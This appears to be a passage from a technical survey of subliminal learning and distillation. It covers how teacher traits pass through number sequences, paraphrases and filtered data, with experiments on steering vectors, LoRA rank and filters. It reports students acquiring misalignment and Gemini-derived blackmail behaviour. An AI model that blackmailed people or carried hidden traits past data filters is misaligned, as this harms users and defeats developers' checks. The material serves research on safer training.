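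Sharing a starting point with its teacher does not guarantee that a student acquires the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen taught classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students only on these teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a small convolutional network, a common design for images, acquired almost none of the confusion. Students with a narrow ordinary network swapped the two labels 41% as often as their teachers, and simulated quantum networks 95% as often. The researchers attribute the differences to how much of the teacher's relevant change shows up in its digit outputs. In the two-weight example, if the model represented numbers as $(1, 0)$ and animals as $(0, 1)$, its outputs for numbers would show none of the change.

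How much a student learns also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the starting point. In Zhang and Chen's digit experiments, students at first learned more as this distance grew, because the teacher's outputs became more distinctive. Beyond a certain distance they learned less, because the straight-line approximation behind the theorem no longer held.

### Which tokens carry the trait

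Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that subliminal learning works through *entangled tokens*, whose scores rise together. A model's last layer turns an internal vector (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B) into scores for a vocabulary many times that size, so it cannot raise every token's score independently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of "owl" and "087". If raising one token's score raises the other's, a teacher that favors owls will output "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to output "087" will become slightly more likely to output "owl".

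Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues later trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and that the students still acquired the preference. Entanglement may contribute to the effect, but it cannot be the only cause.

Schrodi's team instead proposed *divergence tokens*, the rare places in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded these tokens from the training loss. This fits the theorem well, since a position adds nothing to the student's movement if the trait doesn't change the teacher's output there. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a result that also fits. It compares the probability of a biased teacher's text under that teacher with its probability under neutral ones. On average, the logarithm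 of this ratio equals a KL divergence, which is never negative. The text must therefore carry some statistical trace of the trait unless the trait has no effect on it.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is. They do not explain how a few unusual digits lead a student to prefer owls.

### Learning a steering vector

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a *steering vector*, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They defined $v_{\text{teacher}}$ as the difference between the original model's average activations with and without the prompt about loving an animal, and $v_{\text{student}}$ as the shift in the student's activations caused by fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers. The two vectors became more alike as training went on. A control student's shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

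Similar vectors could be a side effect, so the team removed and added them:

- Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but keeping the prompt, eliminated nearly all of the transfer.
- Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to a model without the prompt produced numbers that did pass on the trait.
- Resetting the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait.
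- Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model made it express the trait without any training.

These tests are strong evidence that the vector accounts for most of the trait transfer in the models studied, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. This also explains why meaningless data can transmit a trait. Adding a vector to a model's activations affects everything the model writes, including its choice of digits, and a student that learns to reproduce the digits learns the vector. In further experiments, students learned even random vectors from their teachers, but a trait appeared only when the vector corresponded to one. A vector's effect on digits depends on the model. Vectors from Qwen and OLMo most reliably helped predict text written by the model they came from, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

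If this account is right, a trait will pass only if a steering vector can produce it. Across 16 animals, how well steering worked in Qwen had a correlation of 0.75 with how much of the preference passed. Peacocks fit this pattern only with longer training. Steering worked for them, but the preference did not appear until the team trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

The prediction was less reliable for animal preferences that were not expected to transfer. Both steering and training had failed for four animals, including frogs and rabbits. Yet Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the frog and rabbit preferences transferred strongly to Qwen2.5-7B when they used rank-1 LoRA and a carefully chosen learning rate. They ran each of these tests only once, but a failed attempt at steering still does not rule out transfer.

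Hadley and Gultepe raise a more basic objection. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they steered some teachers to prefer an animal and prompted others to do so. Students of steered teachers learned something very close to the teacher's vector, at the same layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although they acquired the preference at least as well. This does not directly contradict Blank and colleagues, who derived their vector from the prompt about loving the animal, whereas Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to describe each animal. Hadley and Gultepe's other test is harder to reconcile with that work. They froze the model and trained only a single vector at one layer, which passed on the trait from steered teachers' numbers but not from prompted teachers' numbers. A prompt changes activations at every layer, so a single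 vector at one layer may be too simple to imitate it in these models.

More complicated traits may also exceed what one vector can do, as the letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests.

### Accidental links and familiar prompts

None of these accounts explains why a preference for owls should affect digits. The link could come from meaning, as when a cat lover writes more nines because cats have nine lives, or from an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. If meaning were responsible, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental links play a large part. Such links would also explain why another model family seldom picks up the signal. The researchers tried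 only one kind of noise, and they caution that accidental links may not drive the effect in unmodified models.

What the student learns can also depend on the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. In their rank-8 LoRA experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt and 1% with Qwen's default prompt. For students trained with the default prompt, switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, and switching them off only there removed most of it. A word that appears in every training example seems to become an unintended trigger for the trait. This is probably why the owl preference vanished when Vo and colleagues removed the default prompt.

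### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments, transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng and colleagues found that the rise came from the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily at higher ranks, for all four animals tested. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with full fine-tuning.

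The 87% is close to a worst case, because the team chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate that makes the student best at predicting unseen number sequences. With the rate chosen that way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

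LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier, but full fine-tuning also passes on the trait if there is enough data. With 500,000 different sequences, a preference for cats passed strongly at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. With a million, the fully fine-tuned student of a teacher that preferred owls named the owl 86% of the time. Full fine-tuning even worked with 10,000 sequences when a steering vector, rather than a prompt, gave the teacher its preference.

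The lowest adapter rank is not always the most effective. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a student learns to answer in French after a female name. Transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the trait at any learning rate, although the student matched the teacher's probabilities just as closely. In letter counting, ranks 1 to 128 did about equally well, and full fine-tuning gave about half as much improvement. The researchers suspect that the best rank depends on the trait's complexity, but they had only one teacher for each trait, so they could not rule out that the rank of the teacher's adapter was responsible.

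Training all the weights on a modest amount of data therefore seems to lower the risk for both simple and complicated traits. Nobody has shown that this protection holds for datasets as large as those used in commercial distillation.

### Penalties that keep the weights close to the original

Feng and colleagues found that penalising large changes in the weights, which a developer might do to limit side effects, can strengthen the transfer. They trained rank-128 students on 10,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. Without a penalty, the students named the cat almost 0% of the time. They named it 78% of the time with the best L2 penalty, which shrinks all the learned changes by the same proportion after each step, and 80% with an L1 penalty, which sets small changes to zero.

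The L2 penalty compressed the student's changes to each weight matrix into little more than one direction, and that direction carried the preference. According to the team, a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by memorising many details or by adopting one simple change, such as a preference for cats, and the penalty favours the simple change.

Penalties had less effect under full fine-tuning, which allows the whole model to change. Feng and colleagues also trained students this way on a teacher's ordinary answers, from which earlier researchers had removed visible signs of the teacher's liking for Catholicism. Penalties raised the share of students' answers that named Catholicism only from 14% to about 20%.

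### More data, or the same data again

Repeating a small dataset works less well than collecting a larger one. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 sequences up to 40 times. The preference kept growing slowly, but at high ranks it remained weaker than after two passes through 25,800 sequences. The need for data may also explain why earlier results conflict. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1 with 10,000 examples, while Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 and reached preferences of nearly 100% with prompted teachers. However, the two studies also differed in other settings.

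*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a small dataset had enough information about the trait, but sampling one token at a time obscured it with noise. The experiments used teachers steered with a known vector and students that could learn only a vector. Students that saw the teacher's full probabilities recovered its vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences. Students that saw only the written numbers did clearly worse, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

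The two-weight model shows how this can happen. If we add a second kind of number prompt, $(1, 0.1)$, the teacher's output on it is 0.11. A student that matches the teacher exactly on both number prompts must reach $(0.1, 0.1)$ and acquire the whole trait. But $\theta_2$ barely affects the numbers, so the student learns it very slowly. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes the student to about $(0.105, 0.006)$. If sampling noise makes the teacher's second output look like 0.12, an exact match puts the student at $(0.1, 0.2)$, so an error of 0.01 in the output causes an error of 0.1 in $\theta_2$.

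Chen and colleagues derive the general version. Suppose that the teacher has moved a distance $d$ in some direction, and let $\lambda$ measure how strongly movement in that direction affects the number tokens. After $k$ steps on $N$ tokens, the student's expected squared error in that direction is about

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,d^2 + \frac{\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\right]^2}{N\lambda}$$

As training continues, the first term, the part of the teacher's movement that the student has not yet learned, shrinks, and the second, the noise the student has absorbed, grows. The second term is absent when the student trains on full probabilities. When it trains on sampled text, training past a certain point makes the match worse, and more data delays that point. In the experiment, it came after 100 steps with 500 sequences and after 880 steps with 8,000. Fresh answers to the same 500 prompts helped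 as much as answers to new prompts, as one would expect if noise is the problem.

It is uncertain whether this explanation extends to students that can change many weights. In the repeated-data experiment by Feng and colleagues, the preference kept growing long after the student had memorised the sequences, but a student can express a preference more often without matching the teacher's vector more closely. The two explanations are compatible, since a low rank or a penalty limits how much noise a student can fit.

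Li, Ying and colleagues varied the prompts given to a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. Students named the cat in 91% of answers after training on random numbers, 63% after random gibberish and 34% after medical questions, compared with 3% without the biased teacher. The team argues that less structured prompts activate more of the model and so reveal more of the trait. That fits the low figure for medical questions, but gibberish transferred less of the trait than numbers despite being no more structured. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found stronger transfer from single-digit numbers than from the more varied three-digit ones. The choice of prompts clearly affects transfer, but the theory cannot yet predict which prompts will transfer the most.

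### The choice of optimiser

Blank and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and the weak signal from the steering vector was lost.

Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent can pass on the trait if the learning rate is much higher and there is enough data. In runs of 4,500 steps, it transferred the trait with 100,000 different sequences but not with 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. An adaptive optimiser succeeded even with the repeated data. Like LoRA, Adam makes the transfer easier, but avoiding Adam would be a weak safeguard.

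### Text, probabilities and on-policy training

In most of these experiments the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities and with on-policy distillation. They kept the prompts and number of steps the same for each method and used the learning rate that gave the best result. The table shows how often the Llama 3.1 8B students of misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

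| What the student learned from | Harmless prompts on many subjects | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by the teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The student's own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Training on full probabilities transferred the trait most strongly, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' account of sampling noise and with the French experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where text alone took millions of sequences to produce a weak effect. On-policy distillation came close, even though the teacher writes nothing and scores only one token at each position. The first-order result allows for this because the inputs can come from anywhere, so the trait doesn't have to be in the text. The student may also have been producing a few misaligned answers that the teacher then rewarded. Askin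 and colleagues tested this by removing such answers before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of the student's text, and the student became just as misaligned.

Using probabilities also let the team take the text from one model and the training signal from another. One Qwen3-14B teacher had become misaligned through bad medical tutoring and another through bad summaries of sports material. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on that teacher's text and 51.7% when trained on the sports model's. For students of the sports teacher, the rates were 16.4% with that teacher's text and 12.8% with the medical model's. The kinds of question on which students misbehaved also depended on which model was the teacher.

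The text still affected how much misalignment the students picked up, as the low figures for mathematics show. But the Llama students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time even when they trained on a misaligned teacher's probabilities for the mathematics dataset's own correct solutions. Checking that the text is correct and harmless therefore gives limited protection when a misaligned model supplies the probabilities.

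## Filtering the training data, and what passes anyway

The usual safeguard against inherited traits is to filter the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. Filtering takes much less compute than training, and it lets a developer keep a capable teacher while discarding the answers that show its faults. For Gemini, though, filtering the SFT data often failed to remove unwanted traits. It had looked especially promising there because Google DeepMind had found that pretraining and SFT together accounted for most of the finished models' safety-related properties.

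A thorough developer might check the data in four steps:

1. Apply simple rules that discard answers with listed words, broken formatting or wrong results.
2. Have a judge model read each remaining answer and score it for the unwanted trait.
3. Have a model paraphrase the answers, to remove the teacher's characteristic wording.
4. Compare the whole dataset with answers from a teacher that lacks the trait, looking for differences too small to notice in any single answer.

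### Keyword rules and correctness tests

Keyword rules take little compute and are easy to audit, but they are hard to write well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* points out that a search for the letters "cat" would also remove "category" and "scatter". Matching only whole words avoids this, but a search for "bear" would then miss "bearish", which the models in that study represent as the token for "bear" plus an ending.

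A filtering rule can still work well against the specific trait it targets. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) excluded rollouts that revealed the teacher's identity so that the student would not adopt it. A similar rule in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* stopped the student from calling itself Gemma but did not make it any less negative.

Correctness tests for programming problems usually extract the code from an answer and run it, but the student trains on the entire answer, including any text the test didn't check. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found correct programs followed by unrelated text, and a correct solution to a problem about painting a wall that went on to discuss spelling.

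Some developers might prefer to ban certain tokens while the teacher is generating data. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, using system prompts about eight animals and eight emotions. The models continued lists in six wordless formats, such as three-digit numbers. They found the character that a prompted model overused most at a given position, banned it and regenerated the lists. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but never with neutral prompts.

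In a harsher test, researchers banned every digit. When they then asked a snail-loving teacher model for numbers, it wrote "snail" in 1.9% of list items. When they banned the name, fragments such as "snai" made up 2.6% of items, and when they banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%.

Deleting finished answers doesn't force the teacher to write something else, so it shouldn't cause this kind of shift. But most of the characters that surfaced after the first few bans had been slightly overused from the start, and deletion would leave those small differences in place.

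### What a judge can recognise

A judge model can recognise an answer that expresses despair even if it contains no word on a keyword filter's list. But someone has to specify what the judge should look for and how much of it to tolerate.

Stricter judging gained little in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*. It flagged 977 more answers for negative emotion, but 93% of them never scored above 2 out of 10. Most of the student's negativity must have come from answers that no judging run had flagged.

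The relevant data may also not resemble the trait. A judge looking for blackmail would find very little in 20,000 everyday prompts, and before the experiments it wasn't obvious that it should look for roleplay. Lists of numbers contain no meaning for a judge to assess. Anthropic warns that filtering may be unable to remove such signals.

### Google DeepMind's experiment with swapped answers

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a study of why filtering fails, using three traits found in Gemini. It measured date confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, and blackmail as the share of attempts in which the model blackmailed someone in the contrived scenario. It measured negative emotion by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, much as the open-model experiments did.

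The method starts with two training pipelines, one that produces a trait and one that doesn't, and swaps their parts to find out which part matters. The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers: the originals and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail appeared after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the original answers. Training on answers from Kimi and GLM gave results similar to those from the original answers, so the difference was not peculiar to Olmo's data. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts it depended little on which model had answered.

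The team next mixed Gemini's answers with the original ones. In random mixtures, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. The team then tried *rollout swapping*, in which it changed the teacher only for a chosen group of prompts. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts that had drawn an answer mentioning a date. For blackmail, it was 540 prompts that had drawn roleplay. Both traits gave the same pattern:

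| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Original | Present |
| Original | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Original | Absent |

Replacing the answers to between 5% and 7% of the prompts therefore removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A simple way to understand this is to suppose that Gemini's answers to the date prompts push the student towards confusion with strength $a$, and its other answers push the same way with strength $b$. Deleting the date prompts removes $a$ but leaves $b$, which is evidently enough to produce the trait. Replacing the answers also removes $a$, but it adds examples of a model that accepts the date. These push in the opposite direction with strength $c$, so the total is $b - c$, and they outweigh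 the remaining Gemini answers.

The same reasoning suggests a problem for methods that look for a trait's source by estimating the effect of removing a few examples. If any large portion of the data can produce the trait, removing a few examples won't make much difference.

Blackmail was harder to trace to particular prompts than date confusion was. The team also changed the teacher for prompts that drew refusals and for those that drew a remark about being in a simulation. These swaps affected date confusion no more than a random mixture would have, but nearly all of them affected blackmail. In one case, blackmail increased when the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related prompts, and left the other 9,911 answers unchanged.

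### Seven possible explanations

Google DeepMind had listed seven explanations for why a trait might survive filtering. The experiments bear on them as follows, for date confusion and blackmail only:

| Explanation | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts on what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form |
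| The student infers a character that fits all the data, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts don't settle how to behave, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Does not explain the difference between teachers |
| Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Does not explain the difference between teachers |
| Pretraining fixed the trait before SFT began | Ruled out |

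The last three explanations fail because the trait appeared or disappeared depending on the answers, while the prompts and the pretrained model stayed the same. The simple form of the third also predicts that a student that identifies as Gemini will acquire all of Gemini's traits together, but negative emotion did not track the other two traits.

The strongest evidence against subliminal learning is that the teacher and student started from different weights. The team also noticed that the students weren't simply weaker copies of their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. The date confusion results suggest a third reason to doubt subliminal learning, because a signal spread through everything Gemini writes shouldn't depend much on whether an answer mentions a date. This third argument is weaker for blackmail, which responded to almost every group of prompts.

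None of this is conclusive, because subliminal learning may not require a shared starting point, though one makes it much stronger. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Before training, the Llama model never named the cat as its favourite animal. Afterwards it did so in a few percent of answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students. Such a weak effect seems unlikely to explain strong traits acquired from only 10,000 ordinary answers.

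That leaves mild examples and an inferred character. They are hard to tell apart, because an answer that fits a character could also be a very mild example of its traits. For negative emotion, the cause may be frustrating prompts in Gemini's own SFT data, Gemini's answers to them, or a gap in what the data covers. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* shows that the trait can pass through answers in other models, in this case from Gemma to Qwen.

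### Faithful paraphrases

If a trait depends on how the teacher words its answers, paraphrasing those answers might remove it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested the reverse, where a biased model does the paraphrasing and the meaning stays fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes and software updates.

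GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team discarded everything at or below 0.95. The team also removed any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" or "sonar" for dolphins. GPT-5-mini checked samples of the accepted paraphrases for the dolphin and eagle teachers and rejected only about 2%.

The team fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases, and control copies on paraphrases from a model with no special prompt. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as their favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than the control students did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 for elephants, wolves and owls, although the owl result could have been due to chance.

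The preference passed to students even when the training text contradicted it. Gisler and colleagues had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase hostile sentences about them, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies, and the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. With hostile sentences about eagles, it rose by 12.8. Training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the rise, because control students trained on neutral paraphrases of the same sentences named dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%. The team found that the teacher had softened the hostility in only seven paraphrases in the dolphin sample, or 0.3% of those accepted.

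Both judges may have missed some difference in tone. The biased teacher's prompt told it to fill its answers with love for the animal, while the neutral teacher had no system prompt. The dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. These counts are tiny, and Gisler and colleagues did not test them statistically. But they also had no human check of fidelity, and they say they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning.

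A developer using paraphrasing as a safeguard would have a model other than the teacher do it, which should disrupt signals that depend on the teacher's exact tokens. But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it preserves any trait that shows in what an answer recommends or leaves out. In Tang and Yen's experiments, a difference in attitude to harm survived paraphrasing by another model. Paraphrasing is still a sensible addition to a filter, as long as the paraphraser is unrelated to the teacher and doesn't have the same trait.

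### Readable traces and other model families

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, describe earlier work in which a planted preference survived strong filters and passed to students from other model families. This seemed to conflict with evidence that subliminal learning depends on a shared starting point. The later explanation is that the filters missed readable traces of the preference in the text. These traces depend on the meaning of words, which different models represent in broadly similar ways, so students from other families can learn from them.

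Feng and colleagues looked for traces of a teacher's liking for Catholicism in the data it generated. About one answer in 200 contained a word that suggested the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". They repeated the judging with the same instructions but a stronger judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained such a word and 2% of the others. When they generated new data and filtered it with this judge, a student trained on it with rank-1 LoRA mentioned Catholicism about half as often, though they ran this test only once.

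A model's preference may be too faint to recognise in one answer but clear in the average of many. If it shifts each answer by a twentieth of the ordinary variation between answers, no judge could identify it reliably from one example. Averaging 10,000 independent answers shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100, which makes the shift five times as large as the remaining noise.

Jürß and Liò use this in a check on the whole dataset. They convert each answer $a$ into an *embedding* $\phi(a)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute

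$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\left[\phi(a) - \bar{\phi}_{\text{clean}}(q)\right]$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\bar{\phi}_{\text{clean}}(q)$ is the average embedding of clean models' answers to the same prompt $q$. They then list the 20 words or phrases whose embeddings are most similar to the result. If they had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, a term related to the planted subject appeared in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With other models as the reference, the rates were 57% and 11%.

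The check often identifies a general category, such as religion, instead of the exact subject, and it cannot distinguish liking from dislike. The test conditions were also favourable, because every answer in each dataset came from a teacher with the same single bias. The traces varied by teacher, so a keyword list based on one teacher could easily fail on another. When the bias was a preference for the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's data pointed to words like "telly" and "bloke", and Gemma's to "antiques" and "vintage".

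Statistical differences between datasets are also a poor guide to what a student will learn. Kim and Choi's widest ban left the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before, but cut the measured transfer to a quarter of its previous level. Equalizing the average size of the two teachers' numbers had no effect on transfer. Comparing datasets can justify a closer look, but a developer still has to train a student to find out how a difference affects it.

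### The signal in what the filter removed

A filter can make a dataset more revealing by removing answers unevenly. Suppose that prompts of type $x$ make up a share $p(x)$ of the original data and that the teacher's answers to them pass with probability $k(x)$. Their share after filtering is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,k(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,k(x')}$$

Even if every answer that passes the filter is harmless, the mixture of prompts left in the data can reflect the teacher's trait. For example, half of the prompts may be complaints and half factual questions. If a gloomy teacher's answers pass 20% of the time for complaints and 90% for factual questions, complaints fall from 50% of the data to 18%. With a cheerful teacher, whose answers nearly all pass, they stay at about 50%. The gloomy teacher's student also gets few examples of how to respond well to a complaint, which are the examples it most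 needs.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) raise this possibility for their own experiment in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, where the filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the outputs from three biased teachers but almost none from the controls. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that selection can have strong effects even without new text, because training on a carefully chosen part of an ordinary preference dataset can give a model hidden traits. The researchers chose those examples deliberately, so their result doesn't establish how often an ordinary filter has such an effect.

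To test whether a trait comes from the missing prompts or the remaining answers, a developer can delete the same prompts from a control teacher's data and train a second student on the rest. If both students change in the same way, the missing prompts are responsible. If only the biased teacher's student shows the trait, the remaining answers must carry it.

### When to drop, replace or regenerate

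Dropping an answer makes sense when its fault is isolated, such as a malformed tool call or stray text after a finished program. It's also reasonable when the unwanted trait is explicit content, such as the teacher's name. Before dropping a large group of answers, the developer should check whether the student needs their prompts to learn good behaviour.

Dropping flawed examples can also leave a model less skilled than rewriting them would. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes training a robot planner on a teacher's responses, some of which relied on memory that the student would not have. Excluding those responses left 27,110 training examples and raised the planner's success rate from 18.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting them and keeping the versions that a judge accepted gave 40,047 examples and 64.6% success. The rewritten data also did better after a similar number of training steps, 60.2% against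 55.2%, so longer training does not fully explain the improvement.

Replacing the answers is the better choice when a trait depends on a recognisable kind of prompt. The developer keeps the prompts and takes new answers from a model that has passed a test for the trait. This may not remove the trait completely. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* replaced the roleplay answers, but the student still blackmailed more than four times as often as the replacement model, so some of the original teacher's influence probably remained. Finding the right prompts can take several guesses, and each guess needs a training run, but using a small open model makes these tests practical.

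If no small group of prompts accounts for the trait, or if the filter rejects a large part of the data, the developer should consider regenerating all the answers with another teacher. The same applies when the teacher and student share a base model and the trait is serious, because text that looks clean may still pass it on. In Google DeepMind's experiment, changing the teacher for all 10,000 prompts eliminated both date confusion and blackmail. The new teacher will have traits of its own and may be worse at the skill the developer wanted.

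### What a clean filter report supports

When a filter finds nothing, that is evidence only about the content it searched for, at the sensitivity it had. Checking a sample of 300 answers is very likely to reveal a fault that affects 1% of answers, but it can miss rarer faults. In Gemini's case, 89 answers in 10,000 were enough to increase blackmail, and those answers came from prompts that had drawn refusals.

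The filter's error rates matter as much as its verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that a dataset is biased before the check, $s$ the share of biased datasets that the check detects and $f$ its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and the rates that Jürß and Liò report, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.4% with access to a clean version of the teacher, but only to about 5% without it. Real datasets may have fainter or more mixed biases, which would make both figures too low.

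A good report also needs a control, because judges sometimes find a trait in text that doesn't have it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* filtered mentions of an animal out of the training text, then asked a larger model whether the remaining text still referred to it. It asked the same about text from control runs, in which the teacher had no preference, and used the rate of positive answers as a floor. A small difference remained, so the paper concluded only that the filter had brought the text close to the level of the controls.

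The report should state which prompts lost the most answers and name the student and training settings for which the developer approved the data. The approval does not cover later reuse with a lower LoRA rank or a student from the teacher's own family, because a trait that did not pass before may pass under those conditions.

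## Transferring policies between agents

An agent's training data records the teacher's actions as well as its text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $a_t$ is the next action and $h_t$ is the history so far: the task, the earlier actions and what the agent observed after each one.

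One example is a coding agent that has to make a program work with a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, discovers from the tests that this broke something else, undoes the change and writes a smaller fix. A student model trained on this record might learn how to recover from a bad change, but it might also learn to make the bad change first.

### Copying what the teacher did

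*Imitation*, or behavioural cloning, treats every recorded action as the correct answer and trains the student to predict it from the history. For a language-model agent, this is ordinary SFT on transcripts. For example, in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers collected command-line sessions from DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5, kept those for tasks that all four models had solved, and trained two Qwen3 students on them.

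Successful transcripts can still contain habits that harm a student. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next. Students trained on these transcripts learned to write reasoning-only turns and stopped calling tools. Putting each piece of reasoning in the same turn as the action that followed solved the problem.

### Matching the teacher's action probabilities

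In *policy distillation*, the student learns how strongly the teacher favours each possible action. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, used teachers that played Atari video games. In each situation $s$, such a teacher estimates how much future reward each action $a$ will bring. The team turned these estimates into probabilities, $p_T(a \mid s)$, with the temperature formula that Hinton and colleagues had applied to logits. The student then minimises the forward KL over situations from the teacher's own games:

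$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_s \sum_a p_T(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}$$

Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature, but Rusu and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, because a single action in a fast game often makes little difference to the final score. Suppose the teacher assigns three actions values of 5.00, 4.98 and 3.00. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.46 and 0.06, so the student would choose almost at random between the first two. At 0.01, they are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, which is closer to how the teacher plays, since it picks the action with the highest value.

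A student trained this way reached 95% of its teacher's score on the game Breakout. A student that learned only the teacher's best action reached 78%, and one that learned the raw estimates reached 34%. Across ten games, students with a fifteenth of the parameters did about as well as their teachers. One larger student that learned from all ten teachers averaged 89% of their scores, with results ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest.

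Researchers use many versions of this loss. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues warn in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that subtle differences between these versions can change what the student optimises.

### Using the teacher as a temporary guide

A student that only copies has no reason to become better than its teacher. *Kickstarting*, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, has the student learn from reward while an extra term pulls it towards the teacher:

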